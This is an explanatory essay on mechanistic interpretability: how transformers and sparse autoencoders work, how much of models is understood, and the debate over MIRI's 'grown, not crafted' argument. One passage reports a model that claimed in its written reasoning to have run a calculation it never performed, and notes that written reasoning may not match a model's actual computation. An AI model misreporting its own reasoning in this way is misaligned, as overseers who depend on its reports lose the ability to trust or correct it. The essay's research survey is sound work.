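# Unexplained computation in neural networks and the "grown, not crafted" argument

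## How a language model is trained and what it would take to explain one

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use a model like this to pick a likely word, add it to the text and repeat. Almost all of the model's skill comes from a very long list of numbers, which were set by a training procedure that made repeated small corrections on a huge body of text, rather than written by programmers. The people who ran the procedure can print out every number, but they mostly cannot tell what any particular one contributes to an answer. Mechanistic interpretability, called interpretability here, is the research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal numbers. Its progress is relevant to an argument about safety, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute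 (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, bases part of its case against building superhuman AI on the claim that these systems are grown, not crafted.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model uses two kinds of numbers, called weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed while the model answers. The model computes the activations as it processes a particular input, so a question about soup and a question about tax law produce different activations from the same weights. Large models have billions or even trillions of weights, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*.

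*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment to each vector and adds it to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, since all the layers pass information through it and it does no processing itself.

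A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, for example from an earlier name to a later pronoun. The second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing h for the residual stream, one layer does this:

h (after attention) = h (before) + Attention(h before)

h (after the layer) = h (after attention) + MLP(h after attention)

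After the last layer, another set of weights turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

The stream has few dimensions for the amount of information it carries. It is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons (its individual computing units) as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their results onward. The stream's separate coordinates also have no special status. If you rotated the whole space, and rotated the matrices that use it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. The 212th number in the stream, taken alone, is therefore unlikely to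 stand for anything.

### One step of gradient descent

The weights start out random, so the untrained model produces gibberish. During training, the model predicts the next token in a piece of real text, and a method called gradient descent then changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more likely. The arithmetic for a single weight is short enough to do by hand.

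Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", and only "Paris" or "Rome" can follow. The score of "Rome" is fixed at 0. The score of "Paris" is one activation, which is 2 on this input, multiplied by one weight, which is currently −0.5. The score is therefore −1, which gives "Paris" a probability of 1/(1 + e¹), or about 0.27. The real text continues with "Paris", so the prediction was bad. Training reduces a measure of error called the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct word. Here the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, while a perfect prediction would have a loss of 0.

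The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. In this example it equals −(1 − 0.27) × 2, or about −1.46. The minus sign means that raising the weight lowers the loss. Gradient descent therefore raises the weight by a small multiple of the gradient's size, for example a tenth, from −0.5 to about −0.354. When the model processes the same sentence again, it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.33, and the loss is 1.11.

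A real training run does this for all the weights at once, averages over many texts at each step, and repeats the prediction task trillions of times. The calculation doesn't refer to France or to what the weight is for. The same weight also takes part in many other predictions, and its final value is whatever compromise among them training happened to produce.

### What the engineers choose

Engineers choose the model's architecture, including the number of layers, the width of the residual stream, and how the parts connect. They also choose the training text and the objective, which in the first and longest phase is to predict the next token. Fine-tuning then turns this text predictor into an assistant by further adjusting the same weights, using example dialogues or answers that people or automatic checks have scored. These decisions have large effects on the resulting model, but none of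 them specifies the steps by which it should get from a question to an answer.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that humans specify how models learn "but not what they learn". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many universities and institutes, says that developers need only design the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine that they are like a tomato plant, which you can water and weed around without knowing how it works.

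Sharkey and colleagues mention image recognition models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Nobody designed the models to detect fingers. But people who photograph a fish have often just caught it, so fingers helped to predict the label, and gradient descent does not distinguish such cues from features of the fish itself.

### Features, superposition and circuits

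If nobody wrote the mechanism down, someone has to find it, and the obvious place to start is the single neuron. This sometimes works in image models, where researchers have found neurons that respond to curves or to dog snouts. It seems to work rarely in language models, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports, because most of their neurons respond to several unrelated things.

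Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's intermediate work, that the activations represent, usually as a direction. Suppose "mentions a dog" is a feature. Then there is some direction in the space of activations such that, when the text mentions a dog, the activation vector contains a certain amount of that direction. The whole vector is a sum of such pieces:

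h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Each w is a feature's direction, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. We can read a feature's strength by taking the dot product of h with the feature's direction.

Each feature can be read separately if all the directions are perpendicular, but a space of 5,000 dimensions has room for only 5,000 perpendicular directions. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up a bit of the others.

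*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three features, A, B and C, have directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two directions is −0.5. Negative readings are set to zero, as they are in a common type of neuron. The table shows the results when the active features each have strength 1; the middle row is added here to complete the pattern.

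| Active features | Activation vector | Readings for A, B, C | After zeroing the negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, two dimensions store three features without error. With two active, the readings show the right pair, but at half their true strength. With all three active, the vector is zero, so no method of reading it could distinguish this case from one with no active features. Each of the three features also changes the first coordinate, so anyone who treated that coordinate as a neuron and asked what it stands for would find a mixture of all three.

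Whether this is worthwhile depends on how rare the features are. If each is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, then two or more are active together on only about 1 per cent of the inputs where any is active. Most properties of text are rare (few sentences mention a dog, fewer a particular treaty). The overlaps can also be far smaller than a half when there are thousands of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues observed the effect of rarity in very small networks trained on artificial data. A network with two dimensions for five features represented only the two most important when all five were often active, but represented more of them when they were rare.

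They also warned that it was very unclear what carried over to real networks, and four years later Barez and colleagues still list superposition in large models as a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several features do not prove it. As Shi and colleagues point out, you can take two features on perpendicular directions, turn both by 45 degrees, and have two neurons that each respond to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons. Some of what models represent also does not fit the picture of features as straight directions. Researchers can read the directions directly from a toy network, but in a trained language model they have to estimate them from the activations, often with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. When an estimate is wrong, the cause may be the estimator or the assumption that there was a tidy list of directions to find.

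A circuit is meant to describe what a model does with the features it represents. It is a subset of the model's components, with their connections, said to carry out a particular task. The standard small example is a circuit that completes repeated text. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared once and "Mrs" comes up again, "Dalloway" is a good guess. One attention head (an attention layer runs several in parallel) marks each token with the token that came before it. A head in a later layer finds the position marked with the current token, "Mrs", and copies the token at that position, "Dalloway". Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a whole task, which researchers test on a set of prompts that exercise it, from circuits for one answer to one prompt. A circuit of the second kind can correctly describe how the model handles its prompt and still reveal little about how the model handles another.

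### Three levels of explanation

Ask why a model answered "Paris" and there are three quite different things you might be told.

One way to explain a model's answer is to list every multiplication and addition from the prompt to the final probabilities. This arithmetic is fully known, and anyone with the weights can record and replay it. But it is nearly useless as an explanation, because using it to predict the model's answer to a new prompt requires running the model on that prompt. Elhage and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on transformers, compare their work to recovering readable source code from a program's machine code.

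An explanation can also give the meaning of the intermediate quantities. For example, one direction stands for France, an attention head carries that information to the end of the sentence, and an MLP turns it into the name of a city. Most interpretability research works at this level. Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard for it, under which understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal such as controlling it. This requires breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing those descriptions. Testing matters because researchers can easily find information in activations that the model never uses. Shi and colleagues therefore grade claims about a feature on a scale. The claim that some method can read the feature from the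 activations ranks near the bottom, while a claim near the top requires an experiment in which changing the feature changes the behaviour as the explanation predicts.

The third kind of answer explains why training produced this mechanism and not another. Many different algorithms can fit the same training data, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, asks mathematicians the unsolved question of which ones training selects. For the fish, the answer is easy. The arithmetic was never in doubt, the meaning was "fingers", and the reason was that anglers hold up their catch in photographs. This kind of answer is useful because it can also help us predict something about the next model before anyone trains it.

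Researchers know what arithmetic a language model does with its numbers, so it is false to say that nobody knows what the numbers do. But what the numbers mean is still unknown to some degree, and most of the research is aimed at measuring how much.

### What a "share explained" is a share of

How much of a model has been explained is usually reported as a percentage, but two such percentages may not be comparable, because researchers use five different denominators. A direction that accounts for a thousandth of the variation in a layer's activations can still determine whether the model answers or refuses, so an explanation can score high on one measure and low on another.

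- Activation variance is the amount by which activations differ from their average over many inputs; the squared error of a reconstruction divided by this total gives the fraction of variance unexplained.
- Prediction loss is the same loss that training reduces, and the share recovered says how well the model still predicts text with reconstructed activations in place of the true ones, on a scale where 0 means blanking the activations out and 1 means leaving the model alone.
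- Components are the model's parts (weights, neurons, attention heads), and the share explained is the fraction to which an explanation gives a definite, tested role.
- Prompts are the inputs in some chosen set, and the share is the fraction of them on which the explanation holds up.
- Behaviours are the different things a model can do, from adding numbers to refusing a request, and the share is the fraction for which anyone has a mechanism, though with no complete list of behaviours to divide by it can only be a rough judgement.

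## The argument that AI systems are grown, not crafted

MIRI makes its case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, and Nate Soares, its president. The second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the argument begins with early AI researchers' failed attempt to find out how intelligence works and then build it from known principles, much as aeronautical engineers work out which shapes make good wings. Training large networks later produced capable systems, but not the understanding those researchers had sought.

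From there the argument takes three steps.

1. Developers wrote the procedure that adjusts the weights. They did not write the mechanism by which the finished model gets from a question to an answer.
2. Nobody can yet read that mechanism off the weights or the activations.
3. So developers do not know why a model acts as it does.

Hardly anybody disputes that developers wrote only the training procedure, but this doesn't by itself show that they don't understand the resulting network. Nobody designed the human heart either, and physiologists can explain in detail how it pumps. Someone who built a machine part by part can tell you what each part is for, whereas researchers have to investigate a trained network as a biologist would. The conclusion that developers don't understand the network is therefore only as strong as the claim that nobody can yet read its mechanism, and that claim can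 be partly true. Researchers who could read half of the mechanism would know roughly half of the reasons for what the model does.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the arithmetic is known, so an answer to the "why" has to go beyond it. In the chapter's online supplement, on the page *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they compare answering with the arithmetic to explaining a car's differential, which lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds, in terms of quantum fields instead of gears. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) see a peculiar reversal of ordinary science, because a physicist observes something and looks for the formula, while an interpretability researcher already has the formula and must run experiments to learn what it does.

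On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, MIRI answers "Probably" to the question of whether intelligence is understandable in principle, and it doesn't claim that networks will stay opaque for ever. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is a closely related conjecture, that humans can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise beyond their training data. They argue that mechanistic interpretability would be hopeless if the conjecture were false. MIRI therefore seems to be on the optimistic side of this question. Its complaint is that the science hasn't got far enough yet, and evidence could show that complaint to be wrong or out of date.

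### Where the phrase comes from

AI researchers were comparing their systems to living things before the book came out. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei writes that Chris Olah, his Anthropic co-founder, is fond of saying that generative AI systems "are grown more than they are built". Olah made another biological comparison in an earlier 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He said that if an alien organism landed on Earth and could do what these systems do, everybody would be falling over themselves to figure out how.

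Others have described AI systems the same way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, made the same point without the biological metaphor on a Lawfare podcast: because people don't program these models, researchers don't know what strategies the models have learned. Quanta Magazine extends Martin Wattenberg's tomato plant comparison to training, during which researchers are about as involved in the model's development as a gardener watching the plant.

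Amodei gives the most detailed version of the comparison. A gardener chooses the species and provides water, sunlight and a trellis, much as an AI company chooses the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. These conditions roughly direct the growth of the plant or model, but its exact internal structure remains hard to explain even after it has grown. He adds that people understand many systems in principle but not in detail, such as economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain.

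Amodei and Soares both describe AI systems as grown, but they draw very different conclusions. Amodei wants companies and governments to speed up interpretability while AI development continues. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025), Soares presents "grown not crafted" as a reason AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control, and he argues for an international ban on research toward superintelligence. Amodei, who heads one of the companies MIRI wants to stop, shows that a person can accept the description without accepting MIRI's policy.

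I would not follow Amodei, though, when he calls the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Sean Trott lists anaesthesia among the things that people understand less well than a toaster oven, though surgeons have relied on it since the 1840s. Neural networks may be new in that people made them, can inspect and alter every part of them, and still can't explain them.

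### The Deep Blue standard

MIRI's supplement uses Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as its standard for understanding a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Deep Blue's engineers could have said exactly what every number in the program meant, including the numbers it generated while running, and that each meant this "and nothing else". The engineers could also have predicted, with some confidence, how changing a number would change the program's behaviour. The supplement contrasts this with a biochemist who thinks that a protein may be implicated in Parkinson's disease. Knowing that a direction in a model's activations has something to do with dogs is closer to the biochemist's knowledge.

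The people who built Deep Blue described it themselves. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, attribute its success to several factors, including a chess chip, massively parallel hardware, a strong emphasis on search extensions (looking further ahead along selected lines of play) and a complex evaluation function. An evaluation function scores a chess position without looking further ahead. In its simplest form it is a sum:

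score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f measures a property of the position, chosen by a person, and each w is a fixed number that sets how much that property is worth. Suppose one property is a rook on an open file (a column with no pawns on it), with a weight of 0.3, where a pawn counts as 1. A programmer can tell you what the 0.3 is for. You can also predict that with a weight of 3 the program would give up pawns to open files for its rooks. MIRI's description is fair for numbers like this one.

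Nobody can derive from the rules of chess why a weight should be 0.3 rather than 0.35. The Deep Blue team chose most of its weights by hand, but it also tried automatic tuning, which adjusts the program's weights so that its choices better match the moves of strong players. The programmers know what a weight tuned this way multiplies, but its exact value is whatever compromise the tuning reached, much as with a weight in a neural network, so Deep Blue was also grown to a small extent.

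Most of the numbers that a chess program generates during a game are scores, which the program passes back through a tree of possible moves and replies. The programmers can define such a score exactly because they wrote the search. But they can't tell from the score alone why one move beat another, since the reason may lie in millions of positions further down the tree. MIRI claims only that the engineers knew what the numbers meant, not that they could explain every move.

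Not every engineer had all of this knowledge. Feng-hsiung Hsu designed the chess chip, but he admits in a note to the title of *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* that he "did know close to nothing about chess", so someone else had to know why an open file matters. This doesn't weaken the comparison much, since it only requires that somebody on the team understood each part.

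The contrast still holds after these corrections, but more narrowly. People decided what each number in Deep Blue would represent, and sometimes used a procedure to set its value. In a language model, training determines both what the numbers represent and what their values are.

The standard is hard to apply to one number at a time in a network that uses superposition, because a single activation may not mean one thing "and nothing else". Researchers could in principle understand every feature and circuit of such a model and still fail the Deep Blue test on each individual number. MIRI could reply that researchers may choose any units, because Deep Blue's engineers could have given a complete list of parts and nobody can do this for a language model. That seems right, but it is a different test from the one in the supplement.

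### Putting a number on it

Several people have tried to estimate how much of these systems anyone understands. The supplement contains two figures, one for the Deep Blue standard and one for the progress interpretability would need to tackle the big problems in AI. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, quotes Amodei as saying maybe we understand 3 per cent of how neural networks work. His essay also gives the number of features Anthropic found using sparse autoencoders.

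| Source | Estimate | Share of what | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Under 1/1,000 | The legibility of Deep Blue | Judgement; "not a calculated figure" |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 1/50 to 1/5,000 | The progress needed for the big problems in AI | A guess |
| Amodei, in The Algorithmic Bridge | "Maybe" 3% | How neural networks work | A remark, quoted without a method |
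| Amodei | Over 30 million of perhaps a billion or more | The concepts a model represents | A count of features found, and a guess at the total |

Only the last row includes an actual count. Thirty million is 3 per cent of a billion, so the remark and the count may have the same origin, or this may be a coincidence. The fraction is unreliable either way, because the 30 million features come from Claude 3 Sonnet, which Amodei calls a medium-sized model, whereas a billion is his guess for "even a small model". The share for Sonnet would probably be lower. Finding a feature also tells you little about what the model does with it. Amodei writes that Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, and that he expects there to be millions.

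These estimates are consistent with each other, because a researcher might have labelled 3 per cent of a model's features without being able to state the complete meaning of any of its weights.

MIRI's range from 1/50 to 1/5,000 spans a factor of a hundred, so MIRI is candid about how uncertain its guess is. The estimate also depends on what the big problems require. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of revealing tendencies to lie or seek power, along with other faults, which is well short of the Deep Blue standard. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic aims for it to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. A doctor can read a brain scan without knowing what each neuron does. So Amodei and MIRI disagree partly about how much understanding is enough, and not only about the speed of research.

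Eric Ho, who runs the interpretability company Goodfire, predicts in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that we will fully decode neural networks by 2028. This prediction is much closer to the full standard, but he and investors in the technology have a commercial interest in people believing it.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that interpretability will catch up at its current pace, since each new generation of models is usually much more complex than the last. They guess that, as of early 2025, the field had about a thousandth as many people as work on making AI more capable, and a ten-thousandth of the funding. A field that small could grow a great deal, which may be a reason for hope. They say they once advised a major foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could work out how, and that they would still give the same advice.

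Statements from researchers who declined to give a number may be more useful than these figures. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who did early work on sparse autoencoders, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, "strongly seconded" this. Both men study the internals of models and have reason to advertise their field's achievements, so their statements are good evidence about the state of knowledge in 2024, though they don't cover what researchers have learned since.

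### The claim that the problem was solved

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president the opposite, that "recent advancements in the AI sector" had "resolved" the black box problem. The firm later repeated the claim to a UK House of Lords committee in its *written evidence on Large Language Models*. In December 2023 Martin Casado, one of the firm's general partners, told a US Senate forum that recent advances "have now solved this problem", but he didn't name any of them (Casado, 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*).

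Casado was arguing against restrictions on open source AI, and his argument depends on the claim that someone has opened the black box. He writes that open source software is secure because thousands or even millions of people "pore over each line" looking for flaws. This makes sense for source code that people wrote. But when a company publishes a language model, the public mostly gets a list of weights, and nobody can find flaws by reading those unless they can tell what the weights do.

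Interpretability researchers objected. Nanda said that almost any machine learning researcher "should have known that this statement was false". According to the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, Casado acknowledged, when pressed, that it wasn't true. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, the economist Tyler Cowen and the programmer John Carmack. Carmack said he hadn't proofread the statement, and called it "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither the firm nor any signatory has contacted either government to correct the record.

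The episode shows that a false claim of complete understanding reached two governments, and that some of the people behind it gave it up when challenged. It is weaker evidence for MIRI's own estimates, because "the problem is not solved" would be true whether researchers understood a thousandth of a model or half of it.

A milder version of the claim also turns up among academics. Trott writes that a reviewer criticised one of his papers, arguing that we already know, more or less, how transformer language models work, so further research on their mechanisms was unnecessary. He doesn't think many researchers hold this view, and his other reviewers found the topic important. The critical reviewer would have been right that we know the architecture and the arithmetic, but Trott's paper was about how a model uses them to work out what a word means in context.

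### Objections to the word "grown"

Trott points out that the verb "grow" is compatible with the many choices engineers make about a model. Plants grow, but farmers also grow plants, and they make many decisions in doing so. MIRI likewise writes on its website that gradient descent matters for understanding how engineers "can and cannot shape" AIs, which concedes that engineers do shape them. MIRI would probably reply that these choices determine which outputs training rewards, but don't specify the steps that produce the outputs. This is a good reply about the mechanism. It doesn't show that engineers have little control over behaviour, though people who use the metaphor sometimes argue as if it did.

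A more serious objection is that ordinary software is partly opaque too. Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *Grown, Not Crafted* that AIs are code running on computers, but say they are unlike traditional handcrafted software. Trott doesn't know exactly how a toaster oven works, but he assumes that someone does, as people usually do with human inventions. That may no longer be true of a program with millions of lines of code whose programmers left the company years ago. Such programs regularly do things that nobody intended, and their maintainers may need weeks to find out why.

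In MIRI's supplement, Yudkowsky says he applauded when researchers at the Transluce laboratory corrected a model's mistake about decimals by suppressing some of its activations, but remarks that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program. Most software is harder to understand than a five-line program. Still, a programmer who traces a fault through an old banking system will usually reach a line that somebody wrote for a reason, perhaps with a helpful name or comment. Someone who traces a fault through a network reaches weights that training set to their values because those values reduced the average loss. People today may understand more or less of either system, but the two systems differ in kind because someone once understood each part of the banking system, at least when they added it, and this was never true of the network.

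Trott's own reservation is that the metaphor doesn't specify what we fail to understand. He distinguishes being unable to predict which abilities training will produce from being unable to explain how the weights produce them. He imagines a machine made of cogs and levers, which its makers train to emit certain patterns of exhaust fumes. It learns to do so, but unexpectedly also learns to drive. The makers don't know why it learned to drive or which cogs make it drive. Interpretability research on the finished machine could identify those cogs without enabling the makers to predict what the next machine will learn.

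Some critics think the industry exaggerates the mystery. A writer for Tech Policy Press argues that when a chatbot acts unethically in a test and then ethically under a different prompt, the rather dull explanation in both cases is that the model responds to text by generating similar text. The writer grants that Amodei is accurate about the inner workings. MIRI has replied to a related objection, that AIs merely predict the next token, by saying that predicting tokens requires understanding the world. The critic's explanation has some value, because it gives you reason to expect a sinister answer to a sinister story. But it describes the task and little of the method, so you can't use it to predict which of many fitting answers the model will give.

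Human minds are often inscrutable too, and Fortune (2025) reports that some AI experts dismiss the black box problem for this reason. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that neuroscientists know more about the brains of AI researchers than the researchers know about their AIs. They offer no measurement to support this, and it isn't obvious how to make the comparison. Ayonrinde and Jaburi emphasise that researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene at any point, none of which a neuroscientist can do with a brain. The objection doesn't need refuting here, because the experts who raise it accept that AI systems are opaque and add only that people tolerate opacity in each other.

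The argument still applies to the many recent models that write out their reasoning in English before they answer. Written reasoning can be a useful clue to the mechanism, but someone still has to check it against the activations. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda says there are real reasons to think that these written thoughts are informative, and calls the situation "so convenient" but also "very fragile". MIRI argues that they help less than you might hope, because there are already signs that they don't match the model's actual reasoning. Fortune reports a case from Anthropic in which a model wrote that it had run a calculation on a question it could answer almost instantly, but the researchers found no evidence inside the model that it had.

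The plant comparison also has an implication that doesn't suit MIRI, which is that a thing can be both grown and predictable. People grew tomatoes successfully for centuries before anyone had heard of DNA, and they could predict quite well what they would get. MIRI would probably answer that farmers relied on long experience with similar plants in similar conditions, and that nobody has such experience with an AI more capable than any before it. AI Frontiers reports a comparison from the book that supports this answer: scientists can link particular genes to particular traits, but would struggle to predict from a person's DNA how that person would behave in a wide range of conditions.

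People also disagree, separately, about how far experience with a system can replace understanding it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, warned in an interview with VentureBeat against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that we can't responsibly use or regulate a system unless we fully understand its internals. He argues that we judge most technologies by whether they perform reliably in real conditions. This view is compatible with MIRI's claims about opacity.

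Trott ultimately prefers a plain sentence to the metaphor. He writes that engineers know what they train a language model to do and how they train it, but they don't always know why it ends up doing other things, or how it does them. This wording avoids the comparison to plants and leaves it to experiments to measure how much engineers don't know.

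## Reconstruction tests: how much of a model's activity feature dictionaries recover

If a model's activations are sums of feature directions, researchers with a complete list of those directions could rebuild any activation vector from a few of them. To test how close they are to such a list, they collect as many features as they can, rebuild the model's activations from them, and measure what is missing. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a much simpler network trained on the model's activations. They call its list of features a dictionary.

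### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector h and computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this version, where i is the number of the entry:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (h − b) + cᵢ)

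rebuilt h = b + f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Each e is a list of encoder weights, each w is an entry's direction, and b and c are constants that the SAE learns. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so on any one input most entries end up with a strength of zero. The strengths that remain are the sparse code. Gradient descent adjusts all of these numbers to reduce a loss with two terms:

loss = |h − rebuilt h|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

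The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the total strength of the entries the SAE uses, multiplied by a weight λ that the researchers choose, so training favors reconstructions that use few entries. The researchers don't specify in advance which features the SAE should learn. People or other language models label the entries afterwards by reading the texts on which each one is active.

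Suppose the dictionary consists of the same three features A, B and C, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, with encoder weights equal to those directions and constants of zero. When A and B are both active, the encoder turns the vector (0.5, 0.87) into readings of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, as before. The decoder returns 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (−0.5, 0.87), which is (0.25, 0.43), or half the true vector. The squared error is 0.25, while the squared length of the true vector is 1.

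We need more than one input to calculate the fraction of variance unexplained. Suppose there are six, one for each feature alone and one for each pair. Their average is zero and each has a squared length of 1, so the total variance is 6. The dictionary reconstructs the three single features perfectly and each of the three pairs with a squared error of 0.25. The fraction unexplained is 0.75/6, or 12.5 per cent, so the dictionary explains 87.5 per cent of the variance. It misses the rest even though it contains exactly the right features, because the encoder can't recover their strengths when two overlap.

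The sparsity penalty also causes some error. With λ at 0.1, an SAE does best by giving A alone a strength of 0.95 instead of its true value of 1, because this reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths, sets the others to zero, and needs no sparsity penalty. TopK also lets researchers set the average number of active entries per token, known as L0, directly instead of adjusting λ to control it.

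### The splicing test

Variance counts every part of the activations equally, whether or not the model makes any use of it. Researchers therefore also run a splicing test. They let the model process ordinary text up to the layer in question, put the rebuilt activations in place of the real ones, and let the remaining layers finish the job. If the SAE has lost something the model needs, the model predicts the next token less well and its loss goes up. The usual score compares this rise with the damage from a much cruder replacement, the baseline, which is normally to set the activations to zero:

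loss recovered = (baseline loss − spliced loss) / (baseline loss − true loss)

Suppose the true loss is 3.0 and the spliced loss is 3.2. If zeroing the activations raises the loss to 13, the score is 9.8/10, or 98 per cent. If zeroing raises it only to 5, the score is 1.8/2, or 90 per cent. In both cases, the SAE lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 18 per cent.

The baseline depends heavily on where in the model the researchers make the replacement. Zeroing one MLP's output removes only that MLP's contribution to the residual stream, but zeroing the stream destroys everything the model has computed up to that point, and the loss becomes enormous. Gao and colleagues warn that even an SAE that explains the model's behaviour very poorly can get a high score against this baseline.

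They trained an SAE with 16 million entries on GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss by this measure, a figure they put in a footnote. In the main text they prefer to report the computation needed to train an ordinary language model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the SAE spliced in. This was 10 per cent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-4.

The same SAE in the same experiment can therefore be given a score of 98 per cent or 10 per cent. The figures differ so much because, late in the scaling of a language model, reducing the loss a little takes a great deal of extra computation. A small rise in loss therefore undoes the gain from most of that computation. I find the 10 per cent figure more informative, since a frontier model's ability lies largely in those last small reductions in loss. But it doesn't mean that anyone understands 10 per cent of GPT-4. A model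 trained with a tenth of the computation would still be quite good, and an average loss doesn't show whether the splice removed a little of everything or all of some rare skill.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

Three early results are still the usual reference points: Anthropic's study of a one-layer transformer (Bricken and colleagues), its later study of the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*), and OpenAI's work on GPT-4.

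| Study | Model and place | Dictionary entries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer, 512 MLP neurons | 4,096 | 79% of the layer's loss reduction recovered |
| Bricken and colleagues | The same | 131,072 | 94.5% recovered |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, residual stream at the middle layer | About 1, 4 and 34 million | At least 65% of variance explained |
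| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, residual stream five-sixths of the way through | 16 million | Loss of a model trained on 10% of the compute |

The rows of this table can't be read as a trend because they don't all measure the same thing. The percentages in the first two rows use the zeroed MLP as their baseline, the third row measures variance, and the fourth measures computation.

Bricken and colleagues introduce their 79 per cent as an answer to "the question we're least able to answer", and recommend treating it with considerable caution. They expect a long tail of features, so that recovering each further per cent of the loss takes more entries than the last. Their results fit this, since the dictionary that recovered 94.5 per cent was 32 times as large. Some of the entries may also not be interpretable.

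The 79 per cent score also does not measure how much of the layer people understood, because in the splicing test the encoder computes the strengths of the entries directly from the activations. The score would be the same if nobody had looked at a single entry. To test understanding, you would have to write down what each entry responds to, have someone (or another language model) predict its strengths from the description alone, and splice in the predictions. Bricken and colleagues considered this and estimated that doing it naively for 100,000 entries on a single 4,096-token text would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices. The test would need many texts.

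Predictions from labels would probably do worse than the encoder. Gao and colleagues mention an entry that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automatic scoring method gave a high score to the overly broad explanation that the entry responds to "stop" in general. Gao and colleagues expect this kind of mistake to get worse in larger dictionaries, whose entries are rarer and more specific.

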